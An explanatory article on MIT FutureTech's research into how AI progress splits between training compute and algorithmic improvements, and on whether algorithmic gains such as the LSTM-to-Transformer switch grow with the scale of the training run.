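# MIT FutureTech's research on whether algorithmic progress in AI depends on scale

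## How is AI progress divided between compute and algorithms?

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works between computer science and economics. Neil Thompson founded it in 2019 and directs it. The group says on its website that it aims to identify the trends that drive progress in computing and AI, and to study how they affect science and prosperity. AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because they find better methods, and both have happened at once for more than a decade. Thompson and colleagues have asked how much each contributes and whether the two contributions can be separated.

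### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. By early 2026, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOPs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

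Researchers judge a language model in training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text; lower is better. Part of the loss is irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable and no model could remove all the error. The rest falls as training compute rises, regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to it, a scaling law. In its simplest form:

L = E + a · C^(−k)

Here L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, C is the training compute, and a is a constant. The scaling exponent k determines how fast loss falls as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss if k is 0.05, and about 21% if k is 0.10. Small differences in k compound over the many factors of ten in compute between a university experiment and a commercial model.

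Two kinds of neural network recur in this literature. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which led language modelling until about 2017, processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of today's language models, processes the tokens of a passage in parallel and relates each one directly to the others.

### The standard accounting

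Researchers measure an improvement in training methods by how much compute it saves. Suppose an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 100. The compute-equivalent gain is then 3×. "Algorithm" here means everything in training except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the training recipe and the balance between model size and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), one of the group's main studies, defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with compute C. In the example, f(300) is 3, but f(3,000,000) may be different.

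The standard accounting defines effective compute as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, and leaves out whether efficiency gains depend on scale. A lab with 3× better methods and 10× more training compute therefore has 30× the effective compute. Analysts estimate how much of the observed improvement in models should have come from growth in compute, and credit algorithms with the rest. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as the output that extra labour and capital leave unexplained. The method is widely used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and rounds the product down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists yearly growth of about 5× in the compute of the largest training runs and 2–6× in algorithmic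 efficiency.

Multiplying the factors in this way is valid only if a single multiplier holds at every scale. Let the old algorithm follow L = E + a · C^(−k), and let the new one follow the same law with a smaller constant a′. Setting the two losses equal gives

C(old) / C(new) = (a / a′)^(1/k)

and the amount of compute has dropped out. On a graph with logarithmic axes the two algorithms form parallel lines, and the horizontal distance between them is the gain. Such an improvement is scale-invariant: a researcher who measures 3× on a small test run may count on 3× in the largest one. If the new algorithm also has a larger exponent, the lines diverge and the gain depends on where one measures it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments that most of the measured progress is of this scale-dependent sort.

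Erdil and Besiroglu had already noted in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the measured rate of progress depends on the performance target chosen, varying by around a factor of ten in the case they examined. An old model can reach an easy target with more compute, but it may be almost unable to reach a hard one at any budget, in which case algorithms appear to explain nearly all the progress. The paper also noted that some methods help only in large training runs.

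### The 2024 estimate

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the figure that the group has since tried to explain. Thompson co-wrote the paper, a joint study by the research institute Epoch AI and FutureTech. The researchers collected published results on three standard collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank) and evaluated 25 models themselves, which gave them 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023.

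Their starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then let N and D each grow in effectiveness at a constant exponential rate with publication date, so that a parameter or token in a 2020 model is more effective than one in a 2012 model. The data don't record which methods each model used, so they used publication date as a proxy for algorithmic quality. The yearly rate of progress is the fitted effect of time divided by the scaling exponent. This is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year, for data and 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year, for parameters. The sum, 0.96, implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves in a little under nine months. Nearly all of this estimated progress comes from the data term, though neither time effect was statistically significant alone.

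The median estimate was that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, a reduction of about 2.7× each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the later conference version, Ho and colleagues give a wider 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, or a yearly reduction of between 64× and 1.5×.

From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies an algorithmic gain of about 22,000×, though Gundlach and colleagues cite this figure for 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. Physical compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Because the two gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives compute about 58% and algorithms about 42%. A second calculation averaged each factor's contribution to the predicted improvement between pairs of models, and gave compute 60–95% and algorithms 5–40%. Ho and colleagues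 also estimated the Transformer's own contribution at 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×), or roughly a fifth of the algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale.

They cautioned that the 22,000× extrapolation is naive. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of that size. Recent methods might bring little benefit in small models, and older architectures such as the LSTM can be more efficient at small scale. The method also cannot separate better algorithms from better training text, so improvements in data quality count as algorithmic progress.

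Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had changed the scaling exponents. They compared formulas by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred formula, with fixed exponents, had a mean squared error of 0.0486. Giving Transformers their own exponents raised the error to 0.0501. A formula in which all progress came from exponents that drift over the years had an error of 0.0630, about the same as a formula with no progress at all. When they allowed both drifting exponents and the ordinary time trend, the error was again 0.0486, and the time trend accounted for most of the progress. They judged the effect of changing exponents negligible and left it out.

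That is weak evidence against scale dependence. The combined formula predicted as well as the preferred one, so there was no reason to reject it, even though it wasn't needed. An exponent that changes smoothly over time also poorly describes a field that switched from LSTMs to Transformers within a few years. Around 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs, a range in which Ho and colleagues found it hard to distinguish the exponents of the two leading scaling laws of the time.

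### Whitfill's objection

A different criticism concerns the rate itself. The method treats all models of the same date as equally advanced, even though some labs have better algorithms than others. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this matters because labs choose their budgets after seeing how good their algorithms are.

Suppose a lab with an unusually good algorithm can lead the market with a modest dataset, while its rival makes up for a weaker algorithm with a huge dataset. Across the published models, more data then goes with worse algorithms, so extra data looks less useful than it is and the fitted exponent is too small. The estimated rate of progress is a ratio with that exponent in the denominator, so it is too high. If the labs with the most data also have the best algorithms, the method understates progress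 instead. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill estimated 93% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

Whitfill has one piece of evidence for the direction of the bias. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a data exponent of around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues obtained 0.04. Dividing the first by the second suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of about nine. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude, but the factor applies to the yearly rate, so its effect on total progress is far greater. A halving every eight months would become a halving every six years, and the total would shrink from 22,000× to about 3×.

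Whitfill calls the calculation very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of model sizes in their data. They had also checked whether omitting the irreducible loss from their main formula caused it, and found similar exponents with the term included. The factor of nine is therefore better treated as an indication of how fragile the estimate is than as a correction to it.

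Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, largely conceded the point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still defends a severalfold annual rate of progress because different methods and individual case studies point to it.

### Newer estimates

The 2024 figure is now one of several, but it is still used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes the 8.4-month halving as its value for pretraining. Work since 2024 has mostly replaced loss with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and used three families of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute. FutureTech's newer estimate comes from *Is there "Secret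 Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 models and separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. It attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute.

Other estimates measure related quantities. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers efficiency gains from the falling price of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses results from a public competition in which entrants train a small model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as possible. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that needs the least training compute to reach each level of capability.

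| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | about 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scores | about 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | One benchmark, 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× (7.5× between the first and last periods) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | about 3× |
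| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Training competition at small, fixed scale | about 1.6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16–60× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement, including training after the main run | about 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because analysts count different things. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model then looks very efficient because its recorded compute leaves out the compute used for the large one. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason. Better training text also raises the estimates, and Ho thinks it may account for much of what the literature calls algorithmic progress.

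Several of these estimates agree on a few-fold gain each year, but that agreement does not answer Whitfill's argument, which applies to almost any estimate that compares models as labs happened to build them. Whitfill proposes experiments in which the researcher sets both the compute and the algorithm. The newer benchmark studies also assume parallel lines. Mertens and colleagues fit one slope for compute to all periods. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025 that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOPs than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this in detail and assumed that the two rates were equal.

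## What did the group find about compute and algorithms before 2025?

The assumption that algorithmic gains are equal at every scale predates the estimates for language models. Thompson's group relied on it in a 2020 study of image recognition, and gave a reason to doubt it in the same paragraph. A year later, the group published a survey of classical algorithms, where the gain clearly depends on the size of the problem.

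### A lower bound and a ninth power

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered 1,058 papers to find out how much computing power better performance had cost. The papers covered image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and the recognition of names in text. Before turning to the data, they derived a theoretical minimum. Let performance P be 1 divided by the error. The argument then has three steps:

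1. A model's root mean squared error falls at best as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling P takes at least four times as much data, so n grows at least as P².
2. The best image classifiers had more parameters than training examples. The leading one in 2020 had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. To keep that surplus, the number of parameters must grow with the data, so it also grows at least as P².
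3. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as P² × P² = P⁴.

Halving the error therefore requires at least 2⁴ = 16 times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They derived it for root mean squared error and applied it to classification error, which isn't always equivalent. Language models usually train on far more tokens than they have parameters, so they don't fit step 2 as stated, but the derivation still works if parameters and data grow in a fixed ratio.

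A simulation in the paper illustrates why flexible models need so much data and computing. Only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. To reach the same accuracy, a model restricted to those 10 needed 15 observations, while a model that included all 1,000 needed 1,500. With regularization, which discourages a model from using factors it doesn't need, the larger model needed 175. Regularization reduced the data needed far more than the computing.

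The main empirical result comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Across 51 models, Thompson and colleagues found that computation had grown as the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. At that rate, halving the error would require 2⁹ = 512 times as much computation, with an interval from 128 to about 15,000 times. The bound implies only 16 times as much. The bound allows a scaling exponent k of 0.25, while the fit gives 0.11. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted by Mind Matters (2021), the same researchers wrote that by 2018 the NASNet-A model had half the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 breakthrough, and used more than 1,000 times as much computing.

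The ninth power is a rough figure. Computation explained 43% of the variation in performance, and the 2020 fit was based only on the operations in a single pass through the network, which leaves out training time. When Thompson and colleagues used the capacity of the training hardware instead, they found a power of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for the other three tasks. Each of those fits used between 13 and 33 models.

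In 2022 Thompson and colleagues revised the paper, using more data and a measure of computation that covers all of training. Several figures changed substantially.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| Models in the main ImageNet fit | 51 | 80 |
| Power of performance (95% interval) | 9 (7–13.9) | about 12 (10.6–14.1) |
| Computation needed to halve the error | about 500× | more than 5,000× |
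| Variation explained by computation | 43% | 71% |
| Lowest ImageNet error at the time | 11.5% | 9% |
| Extra computation for 5% error | 10^5× | 567× |
| Three years of better algorithms | 10× compute | 10× compute |

The estimated power for object detection fell from about 50 to 16 between versions, so the figures outside ImageNet deserve little weight. The ImageNet result is firmer because, in both versions, the compute needed for progress is well above the theoretical minimum. Thompson and colleagues took this gap as a sign that much better methods might exist. Part of the gap could also come from the fitted equation, which has no term for irreducible error. If some error can't be removed, each further halving of the error appears to require more compute as models approach the floor, which raises the fitted power.

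The revision also compares the field with families of models, each built by one team at several sizes. NASNet's own results imply a power of only 5.3, far better than the field's 12. If that held for larger models, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models would have had an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. Nobody had built such a model. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the curve is steep because the design does badly when small, which reveals little about how well it would do when large. If they are right, extrapolating from small training runs, as the group itself did in 2025, can be misleading.

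### The ImageNet projection in 2026

In 2020 Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching an ImageNet error of 5% would take about 10^5 times more computing than the best model of the day, or roughly 10^28 FLOPs and $100 billion. A ninth-power relationship would give a factor of only about 1,800, which is (11.5/5)⁹. The factor of 10^5 fits the power of about 14 from the hardware data, which covered 13 ImageNet models. The revised projection was 10^26 FLOPs and $1 billion. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such costs, and concluded that deep learning would miss the target unless it became far more efficient.

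CoCa, which set the record on the original labels in 2022, was still in first place with 91.0% accuracy when Codesota's leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), was updated in May 2026. That is an error rate of 9.0%, higher than the earlier trend suggested. Gabriel Manso, one of the paper's authors, noted in a 2024 talk that the trend by date pointed to 5% error in 2026 and 3% in 2029. According to Gill's summary (2024) in *CCC @ AAAS*, Manso warned that the real constraint was the ability to build more powerful computers.

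Computing power probably isn't what stopped progress, however. The largest training runs have probably passed the revised projection, though developers used that compute for general-purpose models, not ImageNet classifiers. The target is also flawed. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had annotators relabel the test images for 625 of the 1,000 categories. About 5% of the images had no correct label among the categories. Their counts imply that the original label was wrong for about 14% of the images. A model that scores 91% on the old labels must therefore be reproducing some of the mistakes.

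With better labels, the result depends on which label set is used. Peychev, Müller and colleagues reported in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that by 2023 leading models had already passed 95% accuracy on revised label sets. The best model that Kisel and colleagues tested reached only 90% on their own revised labels. The 2020 forecast was right about the original benchmark, but researchers can no longer use that benchmark to tell whether compute is the limit.

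### Three years of algorithms, or ten times the compute

Thompson and colleagues also wanted to know whether better algorithms could explain the ImageNet trend. They added the year to the regression as a proxy for algorithmic progress:

log(error) = constant − 0.11 · log(computation) − 0.04 · year

One year of progress lowers the error as much as increasing computation by 0.36 orders of magnitude (0.04/0.11). Three years of progress are therefore equivalent to roughly a 10× increase in computation, or about 2.2× a year. Ho and colleagues later found a similar rate for language models, 2.7× a year.

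The equation gives compute the same slope in every year, so it assumes the parallel lines of the standard accounting and can't show whether newer methods help more in large models. Whitfill's objection to the language-model estimates applies here too. In the 2022 data, adding the year reduced the estimated effect of compute by about a fifth, from 0.082 to 0.065. Part of the apparent effect of compute was attributed to the passage of time instead, as one would expect when both rise together.

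In the 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the time trend. They suggested that better algorithms might mostly have reduced the compute needed to reach old levels of performance and done less to improve the best models, or that algorithmic improvement "may itself require complementary increases in computing power". This last remark could mean that new methods help only in larger training runs, or that researchers need more compute to discover them. Thompson and colleagues tested neither idea and dropped the remark from the main text of the 2022 version. The group's 2025 experiments concern whether new methods help only in larger runs.

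### How classical algorithms gain with size

In classical computer science, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list. In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had, but it gave only one example, solving linear equations. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, checked the claim more widely. They assembled 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, with each family containing the known algorithms for one problem. They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer.

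They compared algorithms by asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. It keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops any constant in front of it, so an algorithm that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps has complexity n².

Replacing a sorting method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n steps speeds up sorting by a factor of n/log n. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 100× for a list of a thousand items and 50,000× for a list of a million. The same method gives a larger speed-up on the longer list because its number of steps grows more slowly with list length than the old method's.

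Sherry and Thompson calculated each family's average yearly rate of improvement at three input sizes, leaving out three families whose improvements they couldn't compare. They compared these rates with the growth of processor performance on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
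| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only when n reaches about 1.06 trillion. Progress within one family can vary widely with the size of the problem. For nearest-neighbour search, the task of finding the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement is 15× for 100 items and about 4 million× for 100 million.

Unlike hardware, which improved steadily, algorithms improved in occasional jumps that these yearly rates smooth out. The average family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm, so a rate of 6% a year is usually one or two jumps averaged over several decades.

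Input size makes no difference to progress in a family whose complexity has never improved, and just under half of the families showed little or no progress even for large inputs. Many of them may have had no room to improve. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work from the group, which found that about half of the problems already have asymptotically optimal algorithms. Another 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. Each added item multiplies the number of steps in an exponential algorithm, so even 100 items can be too many. In 1971 alone, researchers cut the time needed to construct optimal binary search trees, which arrange data for fast lookup, from exponential to n³ and then to n log n.

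Lowering an exponent can also make almost no practical difference. Going from 2 to 1.9992, for example, would save less than 2% of the steps for a billion items, even if the constants were equal.

Asymptotic complexity ignores constants, so it would exaggerate progress if each new algorithm had a better exponent but a much larger constant. The fast matrix-multiplication algorithms that began with Coppersmith and Winograd in 1990, for example, have constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. To see how common this is, they reconstructed the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. For a million items, the improvement was nearly the same with the constants as without them. They could not check the remaining families, where the algorithms may be more complicated and the constants larger.

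The survey shows that a single rate of algorithmic progress can be meaningless without a stated scale, but it doesn't show that the same is true of AI training, where scale means training compute rather than input size. In a classical problem, the input size n describes the task, and a mathematical proof establishes how the required computation grows with n. In deep learning, the developer chooses the amount of compute, and researchers estimate from experiments how fast the loss falls as compute increases. Exact algorithms for a problem also all reach the same answer, whereas a change in training may alter how good a model can become. Only measurements of training can show whether the gap between training methods widens with compute.

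### Approximate algorithms

Li and colleagues extended the survey in May 2026 to approximate algorithms, which gain speed by allowing some error, bringing the survey closer to machine learning. One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route that visits every stop once. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the optimal length.

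Of the 118 problems in the study, 40% have approximation algorithms, and only about a fifth have become significantly faster to solve because of them. Between a quarter and a third of the hardest problems, those with no known exact polynomial-time algorithm, have a polynomial-time approximation. The share of all problems solvable in linear time, where the work grows in proportion to the input, rises from 35% to 43%.

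Li and colleagues then measured the speed-up over the best exact algorithm for inputs of a thousand, a million and a billion items. Input size mattered much less than in the 2021 survey. Between 85% and 90% of problems had no noticeable speed-up at any size, and a few had very large ones. About 10% of problems moved from one improvement band to another as the input size or the permitted error increased. The speed-up for a particular problem can still grow with input size, but most problems are at one extreme or the other, so the overall distribution changes little.

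The paper also argues that a neural network of fixed size can only approximate the exact answer to many problems, because it performs a fixed number of calculations, or a multiple of that number if it reasons step by step. Few classical problems have fast approximations with guaranteed accuracy, so Li and colleagues expect many functions that AI systems learn to lack such guarantees too. They say this depends on classical problems being representative of what people want AI to do, which is a large assumption. A guarantee covers the worst possible input, and a model can be accurate on most real inputs without one. The argument is also about the reliability of a trained model's answers, and doesn't directly address how much compute a better training method saves.

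## Do algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run?

Gundlach and colleagues took such measurements on small language models, published them in November 2025 and revised them a year later. They wanted to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain came from many inventions that work equally well at every scale, removing them from a small model should make training thousands of times less efficient.

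### Undoing improvements one at a time

The researchers began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older form, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because every version of the model could reach it.

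| Older component | Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each layer | Normalization before each layer | 1.87× |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

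Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, position encoding records the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a nonlinear step within each layer. None of the changes to these components doubled efficiency.

The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains multiplied, reverting four components together (normalization, position encoding, activation and learning-rate schedule) should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the car it was built for. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. Curves fitted to models of several sizes give 1.33×, while individual training runs give 2.7×. The single-change gains come from individual runs, so 2.7× is the fairer figure to compare with 3.55×.

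All the tested changes since the LSTM, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a combined 7.9× at this scale. For improvements that are hard to test in tiny models, the researchers used estimates from other studies. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, 3× for better training text, and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Together, these gains multiply to about 76×. The tokenizer figure is probably too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, traces it to a comparison with a tokenizer built from English text but used on many languages. The post also notes that a recent tokenizer compresses text at most 15% better than one from 2019.

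### Where the curves diverge

A factor of nearly 300 was still unexplained, so the group tested whether the gains were larger in larger models. They trained modern Transformers, Transformers with the older recipe, and LSTMs of the kind available before 2017. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11 million. After subtracting an estimate of the irreducible loss, the researchers fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute.

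The scaling exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older recipe and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the modern Transformer's reducible loss and 14% of the LSTM's. To see what this does to the compute-equivalent gain, let an LSTM trained with C(L) FLOPs match an older-recipe Transformer trained with C FLOPs:

a(L) · C(L)^(−0.067) = a(T) · C^(−0.089)

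Solving for C(L) and dividing by C gives a gain proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or C^0.328. With the fitted constants, the LSTM needs

10^(−4.11) · C^0.328

times the Transformer's compute. That is about 14× at 10^16 FLOPs, 62× at 10^18 and 1,400× at 1.3 × 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues report 1,309× for the last of these, because the exponents printed here are rounded.

Part of this widening appeared in the training runs, without extrapolation. In the first version of the paper, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

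The two Transformers stayed much closer together, and so did models trained with the Adam and SGD optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat those improvements as scale-invariant. Taken literally, though, even the small difference between 0.093 and 0.089 nearly doubles the gain from the newer recipe between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOPs.

### Balancing model size and data

The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Later researchers traced the earlier advice to three problems: the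 test models were too small, the parameter counts left out the table that represents each token as a list of numbers, and the warm-up phase of training had a fixed length.

The gain from this correction varies with scale even though no exponent changes. The loss still follows the law from the 2024 study, with one term for the number of parameters and another for the number of tokens. Compute fixes the product of the two numbers, and the developer chooses the split. At one budget, Kaplan's rule gives nearly the right split, so correcting it saves almost no compute. At much larger budgets, the rule produces a model that is too large and trained on too few tokens, and the data term keeps the loss high. At much smaller budgets, it produces a model that is too small and trained on too many tokens. As compute increases, the gain therefore first shrinks and then grows, which a single change of exponent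 could not produce.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the formula rather than by training models, and they assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's rule. The two rules are about equally good near 10^20 FLOPs, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), and the gain reaches 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22.

### Adding up the gains to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000×, the researchers evaluated each gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, where a trend line for notable AI models stood in 2023:

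| Change | Gain by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Scale-invariant changes | about 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two factors multiply to give the 1,309× gain from the scaling fits. The researchers had trained their Transformers with Chinchilla's balance, so the correction for Kaplan's rule splits that gain into two factors without increasing it. The last factor is roughly the 1.33× gain from the newer recipe times the borrowed estimate of 2× for mixture-of-experts. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 in the estimate by Ho and colleagues remains unexplained.

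The first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930× and left a gap of only about 3×. The revision roughly halved the gain from the LSTM to the Transformer. Most published commentary uses the older figures, and 6,930× still appears in the abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper.

The total also depends on what counts as the frontier. The largest training runs of 2023 used far more compute than the trend line for notable models, and at 10^25 FLOPs the same fits would put the LSTM about 12,000× behind. Whitfill has also criticized the 2024 estimate used for comparison, so a close match would prove little. Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, wrote in an online reply that the results would be interesting even if they missed existing estimates by a factor of ten in either direction. Fogelson thinks the findings that matter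 are that much of the apparent algorithmic gain requires scale, and that scale dependence makes the usual way of measuring gains behave strangely. Both findings hold for modest differences in exponents.

### A long extrapolation

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho mostly accepts the argument for scale dependence but objects that the paper involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Ho adds that the project was short of compute. None of the LSTM runs reached 10^17 FLOPs.

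The LSTM estimate extrapolates even further. By this estimate, an LSTM would need 1,309 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. That is more than eight orders of magnitude above the compute used for the largest LSTM the group trained. In the first version, the researchers fitted only results from 10^16 FLOPs upward, so the LSTM exponent behind this estimate came from data spanning less than one order of magnitude of compute.

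Gundlach and colleagues tested how much an error in the exponents would change the total. They recalculated it with the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, a change of about 0.006.

| What stays fixed | Total with a 25% smaller gap | Total with a 25% larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted loss at 10^16 FLOPs | 485× | 35,860× |
| The coefficient a in the scaling law | 17× | 2.16 million× |

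The second row overstates how fragile the result is. In the formula, a is the reducible loss of a model trained with a single FLOP. Changing the exponent while holding a fixed pivots the curve around that point, so it misses the losses that the researchers measured. Anchoring at 10^16 FLOPs keeps the curve near the data. Even the 485× in that row is far more than the roughly 16× that the same changes give in small models. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that the gain grows with scale than they are for any particular total.

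A 25% error is plausible. Porian and colleagues, whose training setup was similar, obtained Transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, a range more than twice as wide as the change in the test. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer. Some of this variation would shift both architectures' exponents equally and leave the gap between them unchanged, but nobody has measured how much.

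Small models also have peculiarities, as Kaplan and colleagues' mistake shows. In the 2025 study's largest Transformer, the table of token representations accounts for nearly half of the parameters (50,257 tokens × 256 numbers each, or 12.9 million of 29 million), a much larger share than in commercial models.

For a check closer to the data, Sanderson and colleagues independently estimate a 20–50× gain from the LSTM to the Transformer at around 10^19 FLOPs. The fits fall within that range if the budget is the LSTM's, giving about 40×, but exceed it if the budget is the Transformer's, giving about 130×.

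### Was the LSTM at a disadvantage?

A poorly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the gap. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate in the same way for all three kinds of model, testing at least four sizes of each and extrapolating to the rest. They removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it memorizing a small dataset, and this lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also used a single layer, because two layers did worse at the smallest and largest sizes.

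Most other settings came from a 2017 study of a 10-million-parameter LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the group found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They concede that an extensive search for better settings at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. For example, researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. If better tuning saved the same fraction of compute at every size, the estimated gain would be smaller but would still grow with size. Tuning would overturn the main finding only if it helped large LSTMs more than small ones.

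Earlier studies mostly found that architecture had little effect on scaling exponents. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that better models shifted the error but did not appear to change how fast it fell, and Bansal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for machine translation in 2022. But both teams measured the effect of more data, and two architectures can respond similarly to data even if one uses compute less efficiently. Ho and colleagues also found a negligible effect on exponents, but their test had too little statistical power to settle the question.

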